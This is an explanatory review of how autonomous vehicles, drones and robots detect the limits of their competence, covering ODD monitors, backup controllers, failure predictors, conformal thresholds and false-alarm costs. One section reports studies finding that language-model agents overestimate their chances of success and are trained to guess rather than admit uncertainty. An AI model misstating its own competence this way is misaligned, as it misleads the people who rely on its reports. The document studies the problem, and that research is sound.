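Detecting that a machine has left its operational design domain (ODD) is useful only if the machine then responds. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from treating the ODD as a fixed description towards using it to trigger reduced operation or a fallback. A developer who relies on such a trigger has to show that the whole chain works, from detection to response. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) sets out how that might look for automated trucks driving between logistics hubs.

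The trucks in their example may use motorways and slip roads but may not drive in heavy snow. The top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three narrower claims support it: the truck determines the road type and snowfall correctly, it recognises from those values that it has left the ODD, and it then carries out a stopping manoeuvre. The general template for the argument had only the first two. The researchers added the third for the trucks and concluded that the template itself needed correcting. The third claim is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that an alarm leads to action.

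All the links have to hold at once. If a truck measured heavy snow correctly 95% of the time, recognised the exit in 99% of those cases and completed the stop in 98% of those, it would handle about 92% of exits properly. These rates are invented. Loba and colleagues report no measured ones because they offer their argument as an illustration. They do propose measurements that would show when the argument is failing in service, such as the share of heavy snowfalls the truck misses and the share of triggered manoeuvres that end in a safe stop. Counting the missed snowfalls would require an independent weather record, because the truck logs only the snow it detects.

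Arguments like this now have legal weight. The UN regulation on automated driving of June 2026 takes a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), so manufacturers must show that their systems are safe enough.

### A simpler controller in reserve

A system can respond to an alarm without involving a person. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance but unverified controller works alongside a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. This general approach is called runtime assurance. The main controller might be a neural network whose behaviour nobody can prove safe, while the backup might only brake in a straight line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation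 Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not match the main controller's abilities.

Deciding when to switch to the backup is the hard part. A car doing 30 m/s, 5 metres from a stationary lorry, is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. The monitor must therefore use a smaller set, containing only the states from which the backup can still succeed. If the backup brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres to stop the car. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, it must also allow for the worst the main controller could do before the next check. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second would take the car 3 metres closer and raise its speed slightly, which lengthens the braking distance, so the monitor has to switch at about 117 metres.

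This calculation requires the present speed and gap, with bounds on their errors, and a model of how the car can move before the next check. Engineers use the term reachability analysis for calculating every state a system could reach in a given time. The car's computer must finish this analysis quickly enough for the result to be useful. The monitor also needs an accurate model of what the backup can do. On a wet road that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the backup needs 225 metres, and a monitor set for a dry road would switch to it with only about half that distance left.

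Engineers can allow for the wet road at all times, but then the monitor will interrupt the main controller on many dry days when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce these needless interruptions. It works out the recoverable states for the current context while the machine is running, and it can choose among several backups. In tests on path-following mobile robots, the method maintained safety when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

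The guarantee covers only what the designers put into the safe set. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems guard against collisions or leaving the road but do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

A handover to a driver has the same structure, except that nobody has verified the backup, which is now the driver. Engineers can calculate a car's braking distance, but they have no comparable way to calculate which situations a particular driver, who may have been reading a moment ago, will recover from.

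### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know which combinations of conditions to permit, especially when a machine has many interacting attributes. An alternative is to derive the permitted region from records of past operation. The crudest way is to use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recorded conditions. But the records may surround a region that is impossible or dangerous, and the hull includes that region too.

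Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped curve around each recorded condition. The curve has the value 1 at the condition itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the height of the i-th curve at a new condition x, the overall score is

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)), with the product taken over all the records.

A condition that lies halfway up two curves and far from the rest scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The monitor accepts a condition if its score passes a threshold, which the researchers set using held-out records.

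The researchers tested the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In one test, they removed a region from the data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted conditions from that region. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the new method 4.2%. When the researchers supplied examples from the region, labelled as forbidden, the new method's rate fell to 0.55%.

The method was also very conservative. In a test against the system's known ODD, more than 99% of the conditions it accepted belonged there, but at its calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The records did not cover large parts of the ODD. Because the score falls smoothly as an aircraft drifts away from familiar conditions, engineers could use it to give graded warnings.

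As the researchers acknowledge, the score reflects where data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. If a fleet like Waymo's had logged many drives through closed lanes and nobody had marked those records as forbidden, the method would treat closed lanes as permitted.

### Conditions that nobody listed or measured

The main objection to this kind of monitoring is that it can check only attributes that someone thought to list and that a sensor can measure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that met the second restriction. The test used an ODD monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, and it limited the aircraft's position and angle, for example to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles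 out and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The monitor could check position and angle but not weather, because the image set contained no weather records.

The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The monitor reduced undetected errors to 15.6% of images, but it also rejected 15.9% that the network had handled correctly. In all, it rejected 20.5% of the images. The network had made errors on about 22% of these, barely more than in the full set, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught nearly as many errors. More than three-quarters of the network's errors occurred within the permitted positions and angles, so the monitor accepted those images.

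The first restriction, that somebody must think of the attribute, is harder to relax. It applies even to a restrictive ODD, such as the one Skoglund and colleagues wrote. Such an ODD excludes whatever it does not expressly permit, but a monitor cannot exclude an object that none of its measurements register.

Adding more conditions to the list that defines an operational design domain (ODD) has limited benefit. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that the boundaries of an ODD are always somewhat uncertain, because traffic is an open world in which almost anything can happen. It adds that a more complex ODD can make the number of possible scenarios grow very rapidly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations. The list also goes out of date. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated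 vehicles* (2021) gives the arrival of e-scooters as an example, and says that automated vehicles themselves are expected to change how other road users behave.

An ODD monitor can miss even a foreseen condition if the condition leaves the measured attributes unchanged. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their runway images, and the network's errors rose to 29.3% in the thickest fog. The ODD monitor could not detect the fog because the recorded positions and angles stayed the same. Detecting it required a monitor that had learned what normal images look like.

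## Estimating competence where limits cannot be specified

A monitor trained to recognise normal runway images detected the fog that Dario and colleagues added. In the thickest fog, it rejected almost all the images on which the landing network made errors, but also nearly 95% of those the network handled correctly. Recognising that an image was unusual did not show whether the network was about to fail.

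When nobody can specify a machine's limits, it has to estimate its competence from indirect signals. Engineers mainly use four signals, each of which measures something slightly different from competence.

### Four signals and three hard cases

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. A common measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. With two possible answers, H is 1 bit when the model gives each of them 50%, and about 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 99%. The measure takes the model's probabilities at face value. A network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" may call a frog a dog with 99% probability, and its entropy will be low.

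Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar a new input is, without using the network's answer. It can be calculated on the input itself or on the network's internal representation of it. A simple version averages the distance to the ten nearest training examples.

Measuring disagreement requires several separately trained models, or several random samples from one model. If their answers differ, at least one must be wrong, unless the task has more than one right answer. A robot can pass a chair on the left or the right, so its sampled movements may lie far apart even though all would work. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts the sampled movements into bins and calculates the entropy, which is 1 bit for samples split evenly between two bins and 4 bits for samples spread evenly over sixteen.

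The remaining signal comes from a second model, trained on records of where the main model succeeded and failed. It is the only one of the four signals that predicts failure directly. But training the second model requires examples of failure, which may be rare, expensive or dangerous to collect.

Three invented cases from driving show where the signals go wrong. A lorry painted with zebra stripes is waiting at a red light, and the car only has to stop behind it. A pedestrian in a dark coat, much like thousands in the training data, steps out at dusk, and the network detects nobody, but with low confidence. A van has a photograph of an empty road on its rear doors, and the network classifies it as open road with 99% probability.

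| Signal | Striped lorry: strange but harmless | Pedestrian: familiar but misread | Van: confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | Quiet if the network recognises a lorry | Can catch it, because the network wavered | Misses it |
| Distance from training data | False alarm | Misses it | Catches it only if the image also looks unusual |
| Disagreement | Quiet if the models agree | Can catch it | Misses it if all the models make the same mistake |
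| Second model | Quiet if it has learned that odd paint does no harm | Catches it if it has seen similar failures | Catches it if it has seen similar failures |

The confident error is the most dangerous of the three for a handover, because the main model gives no sign that it is wrong. Models trained on the same data are also likely to share such errors, so adding more of these models may not help.

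### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitoring has tested whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a network fails when it leaves familiar ground. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested that assumption. If f(x) is the network's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, they define the network's scope as

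D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, and out of model scope if the network gets it wrong. The striped lorry is out of distribution but within scope, and the pedestrian at dusk is the reverse.

The researchers asked how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would provide. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from the original test set and which they had brought in from elsewhere or altered. They tested 27 sets of unfamiliar images on two kinds of network, making 54 scenarios. In a third of these, the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no category for, so the detector was always right to reject them. In more than half of these scenarios, the perfect detector still missed over 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images.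 In the other two-thirds, where the researchers had blurred or brightened the images or altered them to fool the network, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

It is hard to decide when an input counts as unfamiliar. When researchers brightened a set of small photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected the images at the 80.4% step as out of distribution would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one, but accepting them would let through wrong labels on about a fifth of the images.

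Six published monitors also ranked differently when tested on unfamiliar images than when tested on the network's errors. The monitor that caught the largest share of the errors did not have a similar lead in detecting unfamiliar images, so an engineer who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could pick one that catches fewer errors.

These were small-image classification tasks, so the exact figures will not carry over to a car, but the distinction does not depend on the images. Unfamiliarity can still be useful, since accuracy fell as the pictures became stranger, and a developer with no record of failures may have little else to go on. Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping the existing methods but judging them by the errors they catch. They also suggest teaching a monitor what is normal without the training examples that the network gets wrong. In their test, this raised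 the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Three kinds of monitor on one runway

Dario and colleagues applied this distinction in their 2026 test on aircraft landing images. They sorted monitors into three kinds, by whether they check the operating conditions, the familiarity of the input, or the behaviour of the network itself. The familiarity monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The behaviour monitor recorded the range of values inside the network when it located runways correctly, and rejected results produced with values outside that range.

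The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all the images, and the last is the share of rejected images on which the network had made an error.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Familiarity of the image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
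| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The familiarity monitor, like the operating-conditions monitor, did little better than random rejection, in which about 20% of the rejected images would be errors. The monitor of internal values did much better on this measure, although it caught no more errors in total. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% for random rejection at the same rate. The researchers concluded that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

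Adding moderate random noise to the images changed the results. The network made errors on 60% of the noisy images. The familiarity monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The monitor of internal values caught 3.7% out of the 60%. It relies on the network's internal workings, which the noise had disrupted, so it became less useful just when the network became less reliable. This is a reason to combine the two, with the familiarity monitor removing badly damaged images and the other checking the rest for errors.

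Another way to catch confident errors is to give the monitor information that the network lacks. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The method traces each hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, to conditions that could cause it, including fog, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network, which links these conditions by probabilities, then combines them with the uncertainty in the object detector and its data. If fog thickens while the detector still reports high confidence, the combined estimate can fall.

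However, the links have to be right. The researchers also used simulated drives to learn what limit to set on each condition. One resulting rule covers fast driving in heavy rain. If fog in the rule means visibility, as it does in their list of conditions, the rule permits such driving when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbids it when visibility is better. This rule more probably reflects a quirk of the simulated drives than a real limit, and a person should check it before a car relies on it.

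### Early failure predictors for drones and cars

About a decade ago, researchers began training second models to predict when the first would fail. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues built one for a small drone that flew among trees using a single forward camera. The drone's vision software estimated the distance to each object and used this to judge which of 78 possible 5-metre flight paths would end in a collision. During training flights, a stereo camera provided a more accurate map, which the researchers used to calculate what share of the paths the software had judged correctly from each image.

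The second model learned to predict that performance from the camera images and the motion between them, without using the software's output. It could therefore raise an alarm before the vision software had finished. The researchers used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, and kept continuous sequences together so that nearly identical frames would not appear in both sets.

When the failure score passed 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved for 3 seconds without rotating, to get a clearer view. With this system, it flew about 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in, or about 11 minutes at 1.5 m/s. It flew less far without the system, and the difference was greater in dense forest. Some of the improvement came from the manoeuvres, which the researchers had designed to counter two known causes of trouble, sudden rotation and glare. But in a separate test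 on recorded images, the predictor also identified bad results better than the vision software's own uncertainty estimates did. With a much less accurate method of estimating distance, the predictor still worked well, although that method's own confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying bad results.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) applied the idea to a car, aiming to warn the driver early. They had about 150,000 short sequences of Swiss driving, with camera images, steering angles and speeds. They trained a driving model on one third and the failure predictor on another third, and tested both on the rest. The predictor needed separate data because a model does unusually well on the data it was trained on, so its results there would not have shown how it fails on new data.

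The researchers counted a failure whenever the driving model's steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. In symbols, with A for steering angle, S for speed, hats for the model's choices and T for the thresholds, a moment counted as hazardous if

|A − Â| ≥ T_A or |S − Ŝ| ≥ T_S.

The predictor learned to forecast whether this would happen within the next 2 seconds. The researchers then imagined handing the riskiest moments to a person and compared the result with handing over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. With a person driving 10% of the time, the predictor's safety gain over regular handovers was 52.5% when a failure meant a difference of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h, but only 6.9% when 5 degrees or 2 km/h was enough. The researchers suspected that small, meaningless variations in human driving had blurred the stricter definition. The predictor also did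 better than an estimate of the driving model's uncertainty.

Disagreement with the human driver is an imperfect measure of danger. The driving model was not given the car's destination, so when the person turned left at a junction and the model went straight on, the researchers counted a failure even if both choices were safe. The researchers also assumed that the person took over instantly and drove perfectly. Two seconds is a fifth of the ten seconds that the UN lane-keeping rules normally give a driver to respond.

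### Failure detectors for general-purpose robots

A predictor trained for one forest or one driving model is of little use to a robot that people can ask to do almost anything. Many such robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% at new ones. Treating every new task as a failure would make the robot useless, and collecting examples of failure for each new task in advance is impractical.

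The *SAFE* detector is a small second model that reads the robot model's internal values and produces a failure score. It learns from successes and failures on several tasks at once, in the hope that failures on different tasks look alike inside the model. *SAFE* compares the detector with the other signals on simulated and real robots. The real robot attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures recorded for each, and three tasks were held back from the detector's training in each test.

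The figures below are the probabilities, in per cent, that a failed attempt receives a higher score than a successful one. Assigning scores at random would give 50. Each figure is for the best method of its type in that test.

| Signal | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the model's output | 61.6 | 59.2 | 53.5 |
| Distance from earlier attempts | 73.9 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
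| Disagreement among sampled movements | 70.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Second model (*SAFE*) | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |

The second model performed better, but on the real robot it lost most of its advantage over chance when the task was new. The uncertainty figure for simulation covers fewer robot models than the others, so small differences in that column mean little. Measuring disagreement by sampling ten movements instead of one also made the robot models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, while the *SAFE* detector added less than a millisecond.

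On one simulated robot, the detector had predicted 40% of the failures by the end of the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably recognising difficult starting positions or tasks. Warnings this early are best for a handover because a person can step in before anything has gone wrong.

Römer and colleagues designed a detector to handle inputs that are strange but harmless, without using any examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its sampled movements are scattered. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network on observations from successful attempts to copy the outputs of another network whose settings are random and fixed. The copy is less accurate on observations unlike those it was trained on. Across three simulated tasks and two real ones, the detector caught 91% of failures and let 65%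 of successful attempts run without an alarm. When either sign was enough to raise an alarm, it caught every failure but let only 5% of successful attempts run without one.

Requiring both signs makes the detector miss confident errors, in which the movements are not scattered. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead raises an alarm if either of two signals passes its threshold. One signal detects erratic movements, while the other can respond before they begin. The right choice depends on how serious a missed failure is compared with a needless stop, which cannot be determined from the detector's signals.

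The newest detectors also try to identify when in an attempt the failure began. *FailureSpot* (2026) gives each moment a failure score and checks the timing of its alarms against when the failure started. Timing matters because an alarm can correctly identify a failed attempt but come after the robot has, for example, dropped a glass.

### A threshold with a guarantee

All these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing one so that the rate of false alarms has a known upper limit. The developer runs the machine until it has completed n attempts successfully, records the highest failure score in each, and sorts these from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

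k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successful attempts and α = 10%, k is 18.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions as the earlier 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 20 (10%) chance. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of scores, even if the score is a poor measure of failure. Detectors for robots often use a threshold that changes during the attempt, because scores tend to rise as a task goes on.

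The number of successful attempts recorded limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. Römer and colleagues had ten for each of their real tasks. With the simple method above, they could not guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, because a new successful attempt has that chance of scoring higher than all ten.

The guarantee also does not limit missed failures. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it, because its false-alarm rate is zero. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the guarantee does not cover the type of threshold that gave their best results. With a threshold that the guarantee did cover, the detector raised no alarm in 84% of successful attempts but caught only 72% of failures.

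Even for false alarms, the guarantee covers only the average rate across conditions. Suppose that nine in ten attempts take place in daylight and the rest at dusk. A detector that raises false alarms on 1% of successful daylight attempts and 91% of successful dusk attempts has an overall rate of 10%, so the guarantee holds even though the detector is useless at dusk.

The guarantee fails altogether when new attempts no longer resemble those used to set the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 19 daylight attempts and gets a threshold of 0.60. The robot then starts working at dusk. It still succeeds, but every score is 0.15 higher, so any attempt that would have scored above 0.45 in daylight now causes an alarm. If seven of the original 19 scored above 0.45, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to about 37%. If scores shifted downwards instead, alarms would become rarer and the detector would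 probably miss more failures.

*SAFE* set thresholds on familiar tasks and then tested them on new ones. False alarms stayed close to the intended rate in two of the five test settings but exceeded it in the other three. The other detectors in the comparison did not consistently keep to the intended rate either.

One remedy is to make the earlier attempts more varied. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added clutter to the robot's surroundings and reworded its instructions, then used the resulting attempts to train the detector and set its threshold. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on one real robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 on another.

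Those gains should be compared with sounding the alarm on every attempt, which would have earned an F1 score of 0.73 for the first robot model because the robot failed more than half the time. F1 rewards constant alarms when failures are that common, so the score does not make them a good policy, but it does show how far the detector was from reliable. Rajaprakash and colleagues also say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways. To restore it, a developer would need successful attempts from the new conditions, which are missing at the edge of a machine's competence.

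### Learning how much autonomy to allow

A failure detector produces an alarm, but a machine that has low confidence in its competence has options besides carrying on or handing over. It can ask permission, or act while a person watches. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns which option suits each situation. It has four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: a person does the job, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, the machine acts under supervision, and the machine acts alone.

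The machine chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. For each combination of situation, action and level, it estimates whether a person is likely to approve, refuse or override. It then weighs the expected burden of human help against the drawbacks of the action. It starts with cautious limits on its autonomy and may try a neighbouring level as feedback accumulates. The researchers define the machine's competence as the level it would choose if it could predict the person's feedback perfectly, and they prove that it settles on that level under certain conditions. They tested the method on simulated delivery robots and self-driving cars.

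Suppose a car often has to pull out around parked vans. Asking permission costs 3 seconds each time. Acting under supervision costs half a second of the person's attention, plus 20 seconds if the person overrides the car. If p is the probability of an override, supervision is cheaper when

0.5 + 20p < 3, or p < 12.5%.

By day, the person has refused 2 of 40 requests, so the car estimates p at 5% and stops asking. At night, the person has refused 8 of 20, so the car estimates p at 40% and keeps asking. These numbers are invented, and a real system would also have to account for the harm from a collision that the person fails to prevent.

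This approach can catch errors the system makes with high confidence, provided a person has noticed similar ones before. It also suits learned systems, whose competence can vary unevenly with conditions, because the car can be trusted on a street by day but not by night. However, the car learns from the person's judgement, so if someone approves every request without looking, it will learn to rate itself as competent. The approach also depends on how the system classifies situations. If the person refuses only in rain and the car does not record rain, the refusals will appear random. Basich and colleagues later developed a way for the system to look for a missing feature when feedback seems inconsistent. In a new situation the system has no feedback, so its only protection is its cautious starting limits.

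### Language-model agents and their own failures

Agents built on language models carry out long tasks such as repairing software, and a user can ask one how likely it is to succeed. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut did so in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they progressed. Information about their own past failures helped some models but not others.

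The models chose tasks roughly sensibly given their estimates of success, so the harm came from errors in those estimates. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70% attempts the task for an expected gain of 0.4 points. If its real chance is 30%, it loses 0.4 points on average and should have asked for help.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar gap when agents estimated their chances of success before, during and after their work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Agents told to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so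 the size of the gap may have changed.

A developer can correct an agent's consistent overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with its results. If the agent succeeds on 22% of the tasks where it estimated a 77% chance of success, the developer can read 77% as 22%. Like a conformal threshold, this correction holds only while new tasks resemble the old ones.

An agent with a realistic estimate of its competence may still not ask for help if its training discouraged asking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward guessing because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence level t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. At t = 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is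 above 90%. Training that gives credit only for finished tasks would similarly discourage an agent from handing a task back to a person.

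## Deciding when a warning is worth giving

Even a good monitor can give poor warnings, because a machine spends most of its time well inside its limits and the monitor has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one. An operator who has had twenty false alarms in a row has little reason to stop other work for the next.

### Rare limits and frequent alarms

The hit rate is the share of real limits that the monitor catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary periods in which it raises an alarm anyway. Neither of these is the probability that a given alert is real, which also depends on how often limits occur. If b is the share of periods in which the machine reaches a limit, H the hit rate and A the false-alarm rate, then

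P(real, given an alert) = bH ÷ (bH + (1 − b)A).

Suppose a car reaches a limit in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute segments, and its monitor catches 95% of these but gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. Over a million minutes of driving, the car reaches a limit in 1,000, and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also gives 19,980 false alarms in the other 999,000 minutes, so only about 4.5% of its alerts are real.

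| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts per million minutes | False alerts per million minutes | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 100% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Detecting every case where the system reaches its limits would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate has to fall from about 2% to about 0.1%.

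Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Air traffic control shows the same pattern. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the alerts warning US en-route controllers of a conflict between aircraft were nuisances, as were 91% of the alerts about aircraft flying too low. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in one West African system to be false.

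A published false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows how false alarms were counted. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) scores whole attempts at a task, so a successful attempt counts as a false alarm if an alarm occurs at any point, and a failed attempt counts as a hit however late the alarm comes. Scoring over a longer period also raises the false-alarm rate. If each minute carries an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a half-hour trip has a 45% chance of at least one.

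### What a needless alert costs

An alert that is probably false may still be worth giving. Let q be the probability that the machine is about to reach its limit, B the harm that a warning would prevent if it is, and C the harm done by a needless alert. Alerting is worthwhile when

qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C ÷ (B + C).

B is smaller than the harm of a failure without a warning, because a driver who gets a warning may still fail to take over. Suppose a failure does 100 points of harm on average without a warning and 20 with one, so that B is 80. If a needless alert only annoys the driver, C might be 1, and the car should alert whenever q is above 1.2%. An alert with a 4.5% chance of being real is well above that threshold. But if the alert makes the driver take control in dense traffic, and some drivers brake hard or swerve, C might be 10. The threshold then rises to 11%, and the same alert does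 more harm than good.

The rule applies to each alert separately. Even if 15% of a monitor's alerts are real, many of them may have only a 3% chance of being real, and an engineer who looks only at the average will not notice that these do net harm. Designers sometimes decide for a whole class of hazards at once, as Ford did when it made its hands-free system ignore stationary objects at high speed.

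### How early to warn

Timing complicates the choice of threshold. An early warning gives the driver longer to respond, but it relies on predicting further ahead, and the danger may disappear in the meantime. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calls this a fundamental trade-off in collision warning. Large, Harvey and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*, note that pedestrian detection systems become more prone to false alarms as the time to a possible collision lengthens. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb four seconds before the car arrives may well step out, but one who is ten seconds ahead of the car has plenty of time to stop or turn.

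The invented figures below assume that a car meets 100 real limits, that it detects them all no matter how early it warns, and that each successful takeover prevents 100 points of harm.

| Warning given | False alarms | Successful takeovers | Net benefit if a false alarm costs 1 point | Net benefit if it costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s ahead | 50 | 40 | 3,950 | 3,750 |
| 7 s ahead | 200 | 80 | 7,800 | 7,000 |
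| 10 s ahead | 600 | 95 | 8,900 | 6,500 |
| 15 s ahead | 2,000 | 98 | 7,800 | −200 |

When the penalty for a false alarm is small, 10 seconds is the best of these warning times. When the penalty is 5 points per false alarm, 7 seconds is better, although 15 more takeovers fail. An engineer who set the time budget first and tuned the threshold afterwards could miss the best combination.

The same tension affects the robot monitors described in the previous section. Römer and colleagues found that thresholds with a guaranteed cap on false alarms were better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them, because the cap forces the threshold up. Their more sensitive thresholds warned earlier but raised more false alarms when the robot did things in an unfamiliar order. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a simpler way to remove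 some false alarms by waiting until the monitor's score has stayed above the threshold for three consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, this delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres of travel at 30 m/s. It filters out a single noisy frame but not a persistent misreading.

### Crying wolf

The cost rule treats each alert as if it had no effect on the next. But false alarms can make people slower to act on real ones, or lead them to ignore alarms altogether. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect.

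A single false alarm can make drivers slower to respond to the next real one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) had 80 people drive on a simulated motorway, where they received alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Each driver received three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was real delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds, compared with 8.45 seconds at the first real alert for drivers who had already had a false one. By the third alert, when both groups had experienced one real and one false alert, the difference had disappeared. The participants were already driving and were in no danger themselves, so the size of the delay may not be the same when a person has to take over from an autonomous system.

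An experiment with actual takeover requests found no such effect. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 people through six 18-minute simulated drives. Each drive had 15 events, of which the car handled 93%, 80% or 60% correctly. Its errors were either needless takeover requests or obstacles that it missed without a warning. After a false alarm, drivers took over 0.14 seconds faster the next time, a difference that could be chance. After a miss, they were 0.41 seconds slower, which is 8 metres of travel at their speed of 70 km/h. They also trusted a car that raised false alarms more than one that missed obstacles. A miss therefore does harm beyond the event itself, and a designer should include that harm in B.

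The order of events may explain the disagreement. Chen and Liu began every drive with three events that the car handled correctly, whereas the delayed drivers in the other experiment had experienced only a false alarm. Chen and Liu's drives also contained at most six false alarms each, so they cannot show what happens when someone gets 21 false alarms for every real request.

People adjust to the proportion of alarms that are real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek tested this in four laboratory experiments. In one, the share of participants who acted on nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the chance that an alarm was real went from 50% to 90%. Below 40%, more participants ignored nearly all the alarms.

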